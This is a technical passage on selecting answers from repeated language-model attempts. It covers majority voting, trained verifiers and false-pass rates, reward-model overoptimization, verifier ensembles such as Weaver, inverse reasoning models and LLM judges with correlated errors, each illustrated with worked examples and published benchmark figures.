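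Answers that lose the vote can still be useful, especially to someone who can test more than one. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) describes a question on which a wrong answer had 18 votes and the correct answer had four. With 24 attempts per question on GSM8K, the most common answer from the small model Qwen3-4B was right 94.54% of the time, and one of its two most common answers was right 97.27% of the time, so the correct answer was the runner-up in half of the vote's failures. Including the third most common answer added only 0.6 points. On these easy problems, someone who could test two answers could get most of the benefit of the whole pool, provided that the test was conclusive.

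### How failure shows

An evaluator with an answer key can see a vote fail by plotting its score against n. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions with two possible answers each, where a single attempt is right 80% of the time on 60 easy questions and 45% of the time on 40 hard ones. One attempt scores 66% on average. A vote of nine scores 74%, because it wins nearly all the easy questions and still wins some of the hard ones. A vote of 101 scores 66% again, and as n grows further the score falls toward 60%, which is worse than not voting. The "ceiling" is therefore a limit and not a maximum, since the vote of nine scores 14 points above it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, credits Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2024) with finding this rise and fall in practice and tracing it to the mixture of easy and hard questions.

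Voting can also raise the average score while making most questions less likely to be answered correctly. Bahuguna ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Gains of up to 70 points on a few questions outweighed the many losses. The share of harmed questions overstates the damage, since a fall from 10% to zero counts as much as the largest loss, 47 points. Llama was also barely better than guessing before voting. Still, for a user with one hard question, voting with these models was more likely to hurt than to help.

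Without an answer key, a person can't see the score fall. He can see only how strongly the attempts agree, which is easy to mistake for proof. On the questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, Bahuguna found that the shared answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on the questions where its attempts agreed least. These groups contain 59 and 35 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but strong agreement among either model's attempts is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

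Larger models have the same weakness in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose results Bahuguna summarises, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of financial questions, and the models were right about nine times in ten. 60% of the errors were on questions where the model gave largely the same answer to every version. The two models also shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict, so asking a second company's model is a weaker check than it would be if their errors were independent. Since most answers were right, agreement was probably still good evidence overall, but it couldn't expose the consistent errors, which mattered most.

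A model's attempts may agree because it reliably solves the question or because it reliably makes the same mistake. Testing the model on questions with known answers can distinguish these cases, which counting more votes can't. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that marking two attempts at each question reveals how much of a model's error is stable and how much varies by chance between attempts. The same marks give upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of a larger vote, where a vote counts as correct if more than half of its attempts are correct. Anyone who plans to rely on voting can run this check with little effort, so long as the marked questions resemble the real ones.

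### When no two attempts match

Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. If a person asks for ten business plans, bridge designs or programs, all ten will usually be different. Each then gets one vote, and breaking the tie is no better than picking at random.

Programs can still be put to a majority vote if they are grouped by their outputs. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) points out that it is hard to tell from the text of two programs whether they are equivalent, but easy to run them. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on a set of inputs, grouped those that produced identical outputs, and chose from the largest group. *Semantic Voting* (2026) works in a similar way. It allows each program five seconds per input, rounds decimal numbers to six places, and records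 the type of error if the program crashes. It then returns the shortest program in the largest group of those that ran without errors.

Comparing programs by their outputs requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. Requiring identical outputs can split the correct programs into separate groups. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) notes that valid programs may differ on a single unusual input and then count as different answers. As with numerical answers, the vote selects a wrong answer if most of the programs share a bug.

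A plan for a building project or a laboratory procedure can't be tested by running it on a computer for a few seconds. If each part is put to a separate vote, the winning parts may not fit together. Suppose a model writes nine recipes for a roast. Four call for 90 minutes at 150 °C, three for 30 minutes at 220 °C, and two for 90 minutes at 220 °C under foil. The majority choices are 220 °C, 90 minutes and no foil, a combination that appears in none of the nine recipes and burns the roast.

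## Choosing with a reward model or trained verifier

A scoring model scores each attempt separately, so in principle it can handle two cases that a majority vote can't: a correct answer that appears once among a hundred attempts, and a set of attempts that are all different. The selector returns the attempt with the highest score, or one of those above a cut-off. How well this works depends on how often the scores are wrong, and on whether the worst errors occur among the highest scores.

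### How developers train a scorer

The method goes back to Cobbe and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. A developer starts with problems whose answers are known, runs a language model many times on each one, and marks every attempt by comparing its final answer with the known answer. A second model then learns to predict the mark from the text of the question and the attempt. These marks, called *outcome labels*, are easy to produce because nobody has to read the reasoning, but an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out still counts as correct.

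*Step labels* mark each line of the reasoning instead. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites experiments by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2024) in which step labels produced better scorers than outcome labels on hard mathematics. Hou notes in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) that step labels also cost more.

Many general-purpose reward models learn from people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A common training method minimises log(1 + e^(s₀ − s₁)), where s₁ is the score of the better response and s₀ is the score of the worse one. This depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The scores can rank the attempts at one question, but a score of 3 is not a probability, and it may be high for one reward model and low for another. The response people prefer is also not always the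 correct one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models had learned to favour long responses.

A scorer helps someone without an answer key because its developer had answers or judgments for similar tasks. Testing whether it still works on a different kind of task requires some graded attempts at that kind of task.

### What a false-pass rate does to the result

The simplest scorer only accepts or rejects. Take a task on which a single attempt succeeds with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t, its *true-pass rate*, and a wrong attempt with probability f, its false-pass rate. Of all attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. Someone who picks at random among the accepted attempts therefore gets a correct one with probability

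pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, because more attempts add correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion.

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. If it also accepts 5% of the 9,900 wrong attempts, that adds 495, so only 15% of the accepted attempts are correct. If it accepts only 0.1% of the wrong attempts, that adds about ten, and 90% of the accepted attempts are correct.

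More attempts do make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the full chance of success is the formula above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. In the example, this gives:

| Attempts | Pass@n | Selected score, f = 0.1% | Selected score, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
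| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 57.1% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90.1% | 15.4% |

With ten attempts, the two verifiers look about equally good, and both come close to the oracle. The difference appears only when the user relies on a large number of attempts, so a test with a small n is weak evidence of how a verifier will do with a large one.

The limit depends on t and f only through their ratio. A strict verifier that accepts just 9% of correct attempts and 0.01% of wrong ones reaches the same 90% as one with rates of 90% and 0.1%, though it needs about ten times as many attempts. If making more attempts is easy, rejecting correct ones does little harm, but more attempts can't make up for accepting wrong ones. For an accepted attempt to be more likely right than wrong, f has to be below pt/(1 − p), which falls from about 0.9% in the example to about 0.009% if only one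 attempt in 10,000 is correct.

Such low false-pass rates are hard to confirm. If a verifier rejects all 300 wrong attempts in a test, its false-pass rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same 3/N rule that bounds the success rate when no successes are observed. At p = 1% and t = 90%, that rate would make slightly more than half of its acceptances wrong.

With enough attempts, a weak verifier will accept something even on a task the model can't do at all, so the user may not notice the failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts this with a proof checker, which never passes a wrong answer, so a user can generate attempts until one passes and then trust it. Unit tests and language-model judges do pass some wrong answers, and more computing power can't separate these from the correct ones.

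Iyengar recommends measuring the error rates before deciding how to allocate a budget. His method uses a pilot set of tasks with known answers, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task, to estimate how the model's success rate and the verifier's errors vary between tasks. It then sets the number of attempts, the mix of models and the strictness of the verifier. On seven benchmarks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule he compared it with, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting.

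### An experiment with a damaged verifier

Hou measured the effect of a verifier's mistakes. OLMo-2 with one billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou marked all 16,384 attempts against the answer key and then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. At a flip rate of 10%, for example, the verifier had a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 10%. Another version of the verifier checked only whether the attempt had the required format. The efficiencies below are calculated from Hou's scores.

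| Selector | Selected score | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier (pass@32) | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | under 1% |
| Single attempt | 20.9% | 0% |

A verifier that is right nine times out of ten lost 43% of the possible gain. The false-pass formula shows that the loss arises on hard questions. When the model gets a question right half the time, 90% of the attempts this verifier accepts are correct, but that share falls below a quarter when the model gets a question right only once in 32 attempts. With 30% of its verdicts flipped, the verifier did much worse than a majority vote, which needs no verifier.

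The same damage mattered much less when Hou used the verifier to train the model by rewarding the attempts it accepted. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from an exact verifier. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas a selector's result on each question depends on a single pick. A verifier that is too unreliable for choosing answers may therefore still help a developer raise pass@1, and the user then benefits without needing a verifier. When the format check supplied the rewards, however, the model learned to produce the required format almost every time, but its accuracy improved only 16% to 30% as much as with the exact verifier.

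Hou's training comparison uses one or two runs per setting and a very small model. The scoring errors in his experiments were also random, whereas a trained scorer's errors may be concentrated on particular questions. The same average error rate would make its choices much worse on those questions but barely affect the others, so the percentages in the table don't transfer directly to real reward models.

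### Taking the highest score

A scorer that outputs a number lets the selector take the single best-scoring attempt. Iyengar shows that the result then depends on how often attempts with the very highest scores are correct. This rate can be higher or lower than the average among all attempts that would pass a cut-off.

There is a neat rule for one idealised case. Let each attempt have a quality G and a score P, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Quality then splits into two parts,

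G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing the attempt with the highest score reveals nothing about its Z, so its expected quality is r times the expected top score. An oracle would choose by quality itself and get the expected maximum of n normal draws. The top score has the same expected value, and therefore

expected gain with the scorer = r × expected gain with an oracle

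With 100 attempts, an oracle gains about 2.5 standard deviations over a random attempt, and a scorer with r = 0.5 gains half as much. Closing that gap takes many more attempts, because the maximum of a normal sample grows very slowly with sample size. A scorer with r = 0.5 needs about 570 attempts to match an oracle with ten.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, which proves this rule, also reports how badly it can fail outside the normal model. On a set of artificial programming tasks, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect verifier's result at 4,096 attempts. Language models judging real programs, with a correlation of about 0.12, achieved 0.74 at 32 attempts. Correlation measures how well score and quality agree over all attempts, but the selector uses only the top of the ranking. A rank-based version of the rule predicted the judges' results with a median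 error of 4%. Because the rule predicts average quality, it can't be used by itself to work out what share of tasks a selector will solve.

### When more attempts make the choice worse

In the normal model, a poor scorer slows the gains, but more attempts never hurt. They can hurt if the scoring errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The top score among ten attempts probably belongs to a good one, but among 10,000 it is likely to belong to an attempt that received an enormous score by mistake. If the error is unrelated to quality, the chosen attempt is on average hardly better than one picked at random, so the gain shrinks back towards zero.

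A pass-or-fail example shows the same pattern. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the scorer ranks every correct attempt above the ordinary wrong ones. But one attempt in a thousand is wrong and still gets the highest score of all because of some feature, such as a very confident conclusion. The selector then succeeds if the pool contains a correct attempt and none of these high-scoring wrong ones. The chance of success rises from 88% with ten attempts to 97% with 25, then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. With 10,000 attempts it is practically zero, although pass@n is practically 100%.

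*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) is the classic account of this problem. As a model's outputs were optimised against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score kept rising, but the "gold" score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. This can happen even if the model hasn't learned to exploit the scorer, because picking the highest-scoring of many attempts favours outputs that the scorer overrates.

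*Proof-Carrying Cognition* reproduces the effect on a small scale. Each of the 60 tasks was to write a short program made from six arithmetic operations, and running a program showed how many of eight examples it got right. The scorer judged programs without running them. It was trained on 1,000 marked programs per task and used only a program's length and which operations, or pairs of neighbouring operations, it contained. When the researchers chose programs by running them, the average share of examples matched rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they chose by score, the average share peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the score continued to rise.

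In a larger experiment with about ten billion possible programs, the result levelled off instead of falling. The scorer also improved when the researchers ran the programs it rated highest and added the results to its training data. Labels for these programs were about ten times as useful as labels for randomly chosen ones. Someone who can test a few attempts in the real world could do the same, since every highly rated attempt that fails reveals the kind of error most likely to affect later selections.

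### Letting the vote restrain the scorer

Another remedy is to ignore high scores on answers that rarely occur. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the model many times, grouping attempts that give the same answer, and discarding every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold. The reward model then ranks the remaining answers, and the user submits the top k. Here k works like a test budget, because the method counts as successful if any of the k answers is correct.

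Their proof uses the fact that a small average error limits how far off the reward model's score can be for a frequent answer. Suppose quality and score both run from 0 to 1, and the reward model's squared error, averaged over all attempts, is 0.002. An answer that makes up 5% of the attempts can't have a squared error above 0.04, or that answer alone would push the average above 0.002. Its score is therefore off by at most 0.2. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts has almost no effect on the average, so its score could be completely wrong.

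Di and colleagues measure the shortfall from a perfect choice. If the correct answer makes up a share q of the attempts, e² is the reward model's average squared error, and the number of attempts is large enough, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

√(e² / (qk))

plus the reward model's error on the correct answer itself. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Taking the top k scores without the threshold has a worst-case shortfall that grows with the number of attempts. Majority voting can fail in the worst case even when the reward model is exact and helps to weight the votes.

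With the small model Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, choosing the highest-scoring answers tended to work less well as the number of attempts increased from 100 to 2,000. Majority voting performed poorly throughout. Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and beat both methods from 200 attempts upwards. On GSM8K and AIME 2024, it beat choosing the highest-scoring answers only when k was small, and the two performed about equally well at larger k.

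The user has to set the threshold, but the value used in the proof depends on how often the correct answer occurs, which the user doesn't know. Di and colleagues mostly used 0.5%. At that threshold, the method will usually discard a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, however highly the reward model rates it. Best-of-Majority protects the user from the scorer's worst mistakes by discarding the rarest answers, including correct ones that can make up much of the difference between pass@n and pass@1 on hard tasks.

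### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues keep the rare answers and try to build a better scorer. Their system, Weaver, combines up to 33 openly available reward models and language-model judges. Averaging the scores works badly because the verifiers differ widely in accuracy and the poor ones count as much as the good ones. Weighting them by accuracy would normally require a large set of attempts already marked correct or incorrect, but Weaver estimates most of what it needs to set the weights from how often the verifiers agree.

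Suppose half of the attempts are correct and two verifiers judge them. If both are guessing, they agree half the time. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With at least three verifiers, we can also work backwards and use the agreement rate of each pair to estimate each verifier's accuracy, provided that most of them are better than chance. If several verifiers share a bias, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

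Weaver puts all the scores on a common scale and turns each into an acceptance or a rejection. It drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, unless the mix of right and wrong attempts makes that plausible. It estimates each remaining verifier's true-pass and false-pass rates from how often the verifiers agree, and combines their verdicts into a probability that the attempt is correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the attempt is correct by the verifier's true-pass rate divided by its false-pass rate. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, while one with rates of 60% and 50% raises them by only a fifth.

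The table shows averages over four tests: MATH500, GPQA Diamond, and questions from the knowledge tests MMLU (at college level) and MMLU Pro. Llama 3.3 70B made 100 attempts per question. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Selector | Selected score | Verifier gap | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.4% | 23.5 points | 0% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points | 3% |
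| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 points | 16% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points | 82% |
| Oracle (pass@100) | 91.9% | 0 points | 100% |

The reward models in the second and fourth rows came from the top of RewardBench, a public ranking. The highest-ranked model was barely better than a majority vote, so a high general ranking does not guarantee that a reward model will choose well on a particular task.

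Weaver fell much further short of the oracle with a weaker model. When Llama 3.1 8B produced the attempts and only small verifiers judged them, Weaver averaged 70.0%, against 57.2% for the majority vote and 97.4% for the oracle. The 27.4-point gap to the oracle overstates how much of the model's ability Weaver missed, because three of the four tests are multiple-choice and a hundred attempts include many lucky guesses. But on MATH500, where guessing helps little, Weaver still scored 80.0% against the oracle's 99.2%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report trouble on a set of olympiad-style problems where the small model was right in only about a tenth of its attempts.

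Weaver needs some labeled data, though less than ordinary training. It used the answers to about 1% of the test questions to estimate how many attempts were correct and to set the cut-offs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had also removed reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' own training questions. In one comparison, dropping verifiers with lopsided verdicts raised Weaver's average score from 79.4% to 85.2%, and nearly all of that gain came from GPQA Diamond. A user with a new kind of task, no labeled examples and no idea which verifiers suit it should expect less than 87.7%.

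Running dozens of large verifiers on every attempt takes a lot of compute, but the user may not have to do it. A model with about 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores, retained about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. It was trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%, so the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

### Reasoning backwards from the answer

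A verifier can also check whether the reasoning fits the answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trains a second language model to take a question and an answer and produce the reasoning that leads to that answer. To judge an attempt without an answer key, Korman gives this inverse model the question and the attempt's own answer, and calculates how probable the attempt's reasoning is, on average per token. If the model has learned what reasoning towards correct answers looks like, a correct attempt should get a higher probability than a wrong one.

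Training on correct attempts alone didn't work well, because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a penalty that applies unless the reasoning in correct attempts is more probable, by a set margin, than the reasoning in wrong attempts at the same question. This part of the training can use only questions that the original model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

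The evaluation also covers only such mixed questions, but for a different reason. Every selector succeeds if all 32 attempts at a question are correct and fails if all are wrong, so including these questions would bring the selectors' scores closer together without measuring their skill. Korman tested the method with the very small model Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four given numbers to reach a target.

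| Selector, 32 attempts | Countdown (3,483 mixed questions) | GSM8K (472 mixed questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Original model's own confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random attempt | 56.1% | 63.8% |

These percentages are not comparable with selected scores on whole test sets, because they cover only mixed questions, on which the oracle always scores 100%. Selection efficiency avoids this problem, because an unmixed question adds the same amount to the selected score, pass@1 and pass@n, and so cancels out of the formula. On Countdown, the inverse model's efficiency is 93%, against 44% for the vote. On GSM8K, they are 35% and 32%, a difference of about five questions in a test set of 1,319.

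The inverse model and the majority vote nearly tied on GSM8K overall, but each did better on a different kind of question. On the 141 questions where correct attempts were in the minority, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On the other 331, the vote was right 99.7% of the time and the inverse model 92.7%. Using the inverse model for the first group and the vote for the second could outperform either method alone, but a user can't tell which group a question belongs to.

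The inverse model can also reduce the number of attempts a user needs. The user can stop at the first attempt whose score passes a threshold, whereas voting requires several attempts that agree. On Countdown, stopping this way took about four attempts on average and gave 96.2%, almost the same as using the full set of attempts.

Countdown is an easy test for a verifier, though. Korman suggests that the method does better there because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much more about the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K question. The expression also makes a trained verifier unnecessary, since anyone with a calculator can check whether it equals the target. On GSM8K, where the final number can't be checked this way, the inverse model was hardly better than counting votes.

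## Letting a language model check the answers

Training a scorer requires marked attempts at similar tasks. Someone who has none can instead paste the attempts they want checked into an ordinary chat window and ask a language model which one is right. This takes no skill and little money, so if it worked well, almost anyone could get close to pass@n.

### How to ask

The simplest procedure is to have the model judge one attempt at a time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question and a proposed answer, and had it reason in writing before finishing with "correct" or "incorrect". They drew up to ten attempts, stopping when the judge accepted one, and kept the tenth if it rejected them all. Some prompts are much more demanding, such as one in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) that requires the model to quote each sentence of a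 proof in turn before commenting on it.

If the judge accepts several attempts, the user needs a ranking, and simple scores often tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which had checked the new query against the original database. A judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 runs, although its written comments mentioned the difference. The researchers then used a 20-level scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. The correct attempt then scored higher in 77 runs and lower in 23. Breaking the ties in the 1-to-5 scores at random would have picked the correct attempt in about 56 runs.

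A user can also collect many verdicts on the same attempt and average them. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, a single verdict ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74.7% of the time, and averaging 16 verdicts raised this to 77.5%. Averaging reduces the chance variation between verdicts, but it can't reveal a flaw that the judge overlooks every time.

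Comparing every pair of attempts takes many calls, since 20 attempts form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues instead arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, so a judge's preference for one position cancels out on average. They then compare all the attempts with a few leaders. For 20 attempts and three leaders, the procedure takes 74 comparisons.

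The judge can be a different model from the one that made the attempts. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them, the score rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. The oracle score was 92.1%, so the selection efficiency was 38%. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults, the same judge chose among three attempts, one from each of three models. Its choices scored 78.2%, compared with 76.1% for a random choice and 84.4% for the oracle, so the efficiency was 25%. Always choosing the attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have scored 76.8%.

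*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) objects that the scores a language model judge gives are often close together and leave no record of what the judge checked. The transcript of an attempt may also omit the final state of the files, which the judge needs. In the paper's alternative, language models propose and review checks, but only an ordinary program can mark an attempt as passing.

### Rescued and spoiled answers

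A judge can replace a wrong answer with a right one, but it can also do the opposite. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, turns this into an accounting rule. Suppose that without a judge the user would take the first attempt. A task is *recoverable* if the first attempt is wrong but another attempt in the pool is correct. Let R be the share of tasks that are recoverable and C the share on which the first attempt is correct. The *capture rate* q is the share of recoverable tasks on which the judge picks a correct attempt, and the *harm rate* h is the share of correct first attempts that it swaps for a wrong one. Then

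gain = R × q − C × h

Selection helps only if R × q is larger than C × h, where R is pass@n minus pass@1 and C is pass@1. If the judge gives no usable answer, the user keeps the first attempt. Dividing the net gain, R × q − C × h, by R gives the selection efficiency, q − h × C/R. When first attempts are usually right and few tasks are recoverable, even a small harm rate can outweigh the rescues.

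Hu tested the rule on stored pools of five attempts by the open model Qwen3.6-35B, so that every selector chose from the same attempts. One set of pools came from three rounds of answers to GPQA-Diamond, and another from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge was a language model from the same family.

| | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | 594 | 2,888 |
| First attempt correct | 283 (47.6%) | 2,089 (72.3%) |
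| Recoverable | 18 (3.03%) | 339 (11.7%) |
| Rescued by the judge | 5 (28% of recoverable) | 199 (59%) |
| Spoiled by the judge | 15 (5.3% of correct) | 98 (4.7%) |
| Gain | −1.68 points | +3.50 points |
| Selection efficiency | −56% | 30% |

The harm rates are nearly the same, but on GPQA-Diamond there were few wrong answers a judge could fix. A perfect selector could have added only 3.03 points, because 520 of the 594 pools (87.5%) contained the same answer five times. The judge fixed five wrong answers, so it could raise accuracy only if it switched no more than four correct answers to wrong ones. A second judge, a smaller model from another family, switched 20, so it would have lowered accuracy even if it had fixed all 18 recoverable cases.

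The harm rate of 5.3% also makes the first judge look safer than it was. A judge cannot spoil a pool of five identical answers, so all 15 spoiled cases were among the other 74 pools. Of those 74 pools, 18 were recoverable, so at most 56 had a correct first attempt. The judge therefore spoiled at least 27% of the cases where the answers differed and the first was right. The size of the loss is uncertain because these counts are small and the three rounds repeat the same questions.

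Where users can take a majority vote, the rule should start from the vote instead of the first attempt. On 750 pools of hard mathematics problems, the judge from the same family corrected 17 of the vote's wrong answers but replaced 41 of its correct answers with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

The gap on GPQA-Diamond varies between experiments. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, Hu found that only 0.67% of the pools were recoverable and 94.4% held five identical answers. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a gap of 38 points over a hundred attempts with Llama 3.3 70B, partly because of lucky guesses. The gap depends on the task, the model, the number of attempts and how much the sampling settings let the answers vary, so an evaluator has to measure it for each combination, along with the judge's capture and harm rates, on a set of tasks with known answers.

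### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a sudoku can require exploring many possibilities, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. A question about an obscure chemical reaction has no such easy check, because the judge needs much the same knowledge as the person answering.

Lu and colleagues found this pattern across nine kinds of task, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared accuracy among accepted answers with accuracy among all answers. The improvement was larger on logic puzzles and school mathematics than on tests of general and scientific knowledge. Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family.

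If a model answers wrongly because it has learned something false, it will probably rely on the same falsehood when it checks the answer. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model being judged. Stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. This overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own provider.

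### Facts a model recognises but can't produce

Checking a single fact can be easier than producing it, even though there is nothing to work out. *The Future of Facts* asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score half the time, but when asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Suppose two people propose different scores for such a game and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in about 18%.

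How much this helps someone choosing among n attempts depends on how the 50% is spread across games. If the model has an even chance of producing the right score for every game, a judge with these error rates would raise the share of correct answers to 87%, by the false-pass formula. If the model always gets half of the games right and never the others, no pool contains both right and wrong answers, so the judge can't raise the share at all. The model may also be worse at rejecting its own wrong scores than the ones the researchers altered. But a person who already has a short list of candidates can use the model to recognise the right answer, even if the model would never have produced it, and so do better than the model's pass@n.

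To see how this gap arises, the researchers trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

When a fact changes, models can become worse at checking answers than at producing them. After further training on a new answer, the models produced only that answer but confirmed both it and the old one. Current models show some signs of this with the weekly American music chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. More reasoning didn't close the gap between producing and confirming, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to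 accept both right and wrong statements.

### Asking a second model

A judge can raise the score without being good at selecting, by working out its own answer and picking the attempt that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving by also having each judge answer the questions without seeing the attempts. The first test used Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. Pass@1 was 55.6%, the majority vote scored 58.9% and the oracle scored 78.8%. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 62.0% when it chose among the attempts and 54.1% when it answered alone, though it saw only half as many video frames as Qwen. The attempts helped it, but its selection efficiency was only 28%. Four weaker judges did no better than the majority vote.

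On another video test, TempCompass, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 chose among Qwen's attempts and beat the vote by almost eight points. Muse scored about a point higher when it answered the questions itself, so a user with access to it had no reason to collect Qwen's attempts. Someone who already uses the strongest available model has no stronger judge, so such gains are a poor guide to what they can achieve.

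The order of the options can also bias weak judges. On a five-option test, the small model Phi-3.5-Vision picked option A up to 8 points more often than A was correct, while the stronger judges stayed within 1.4 points.

A second model can be useful even if nobody asks it for a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and calculate how probable it finds each token. If the first model confidently writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that gives "1942" a low probability signals a likely error. Their measure is

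surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

Each reported figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, while the first model's uncertainty about its own answer averaged 0.59. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct gave only 0.52. On GSM8K, having the second model solve the problem and checking whether the answers matched worked far better (0.90) than measuring its surprise (0.62).

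The models had up to eight billion parameters. The signal fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's uncertainty scored 0.85.

The strongest models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With those figures, if one judge is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is roughly 60%, instead of 8%. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation r among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

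n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

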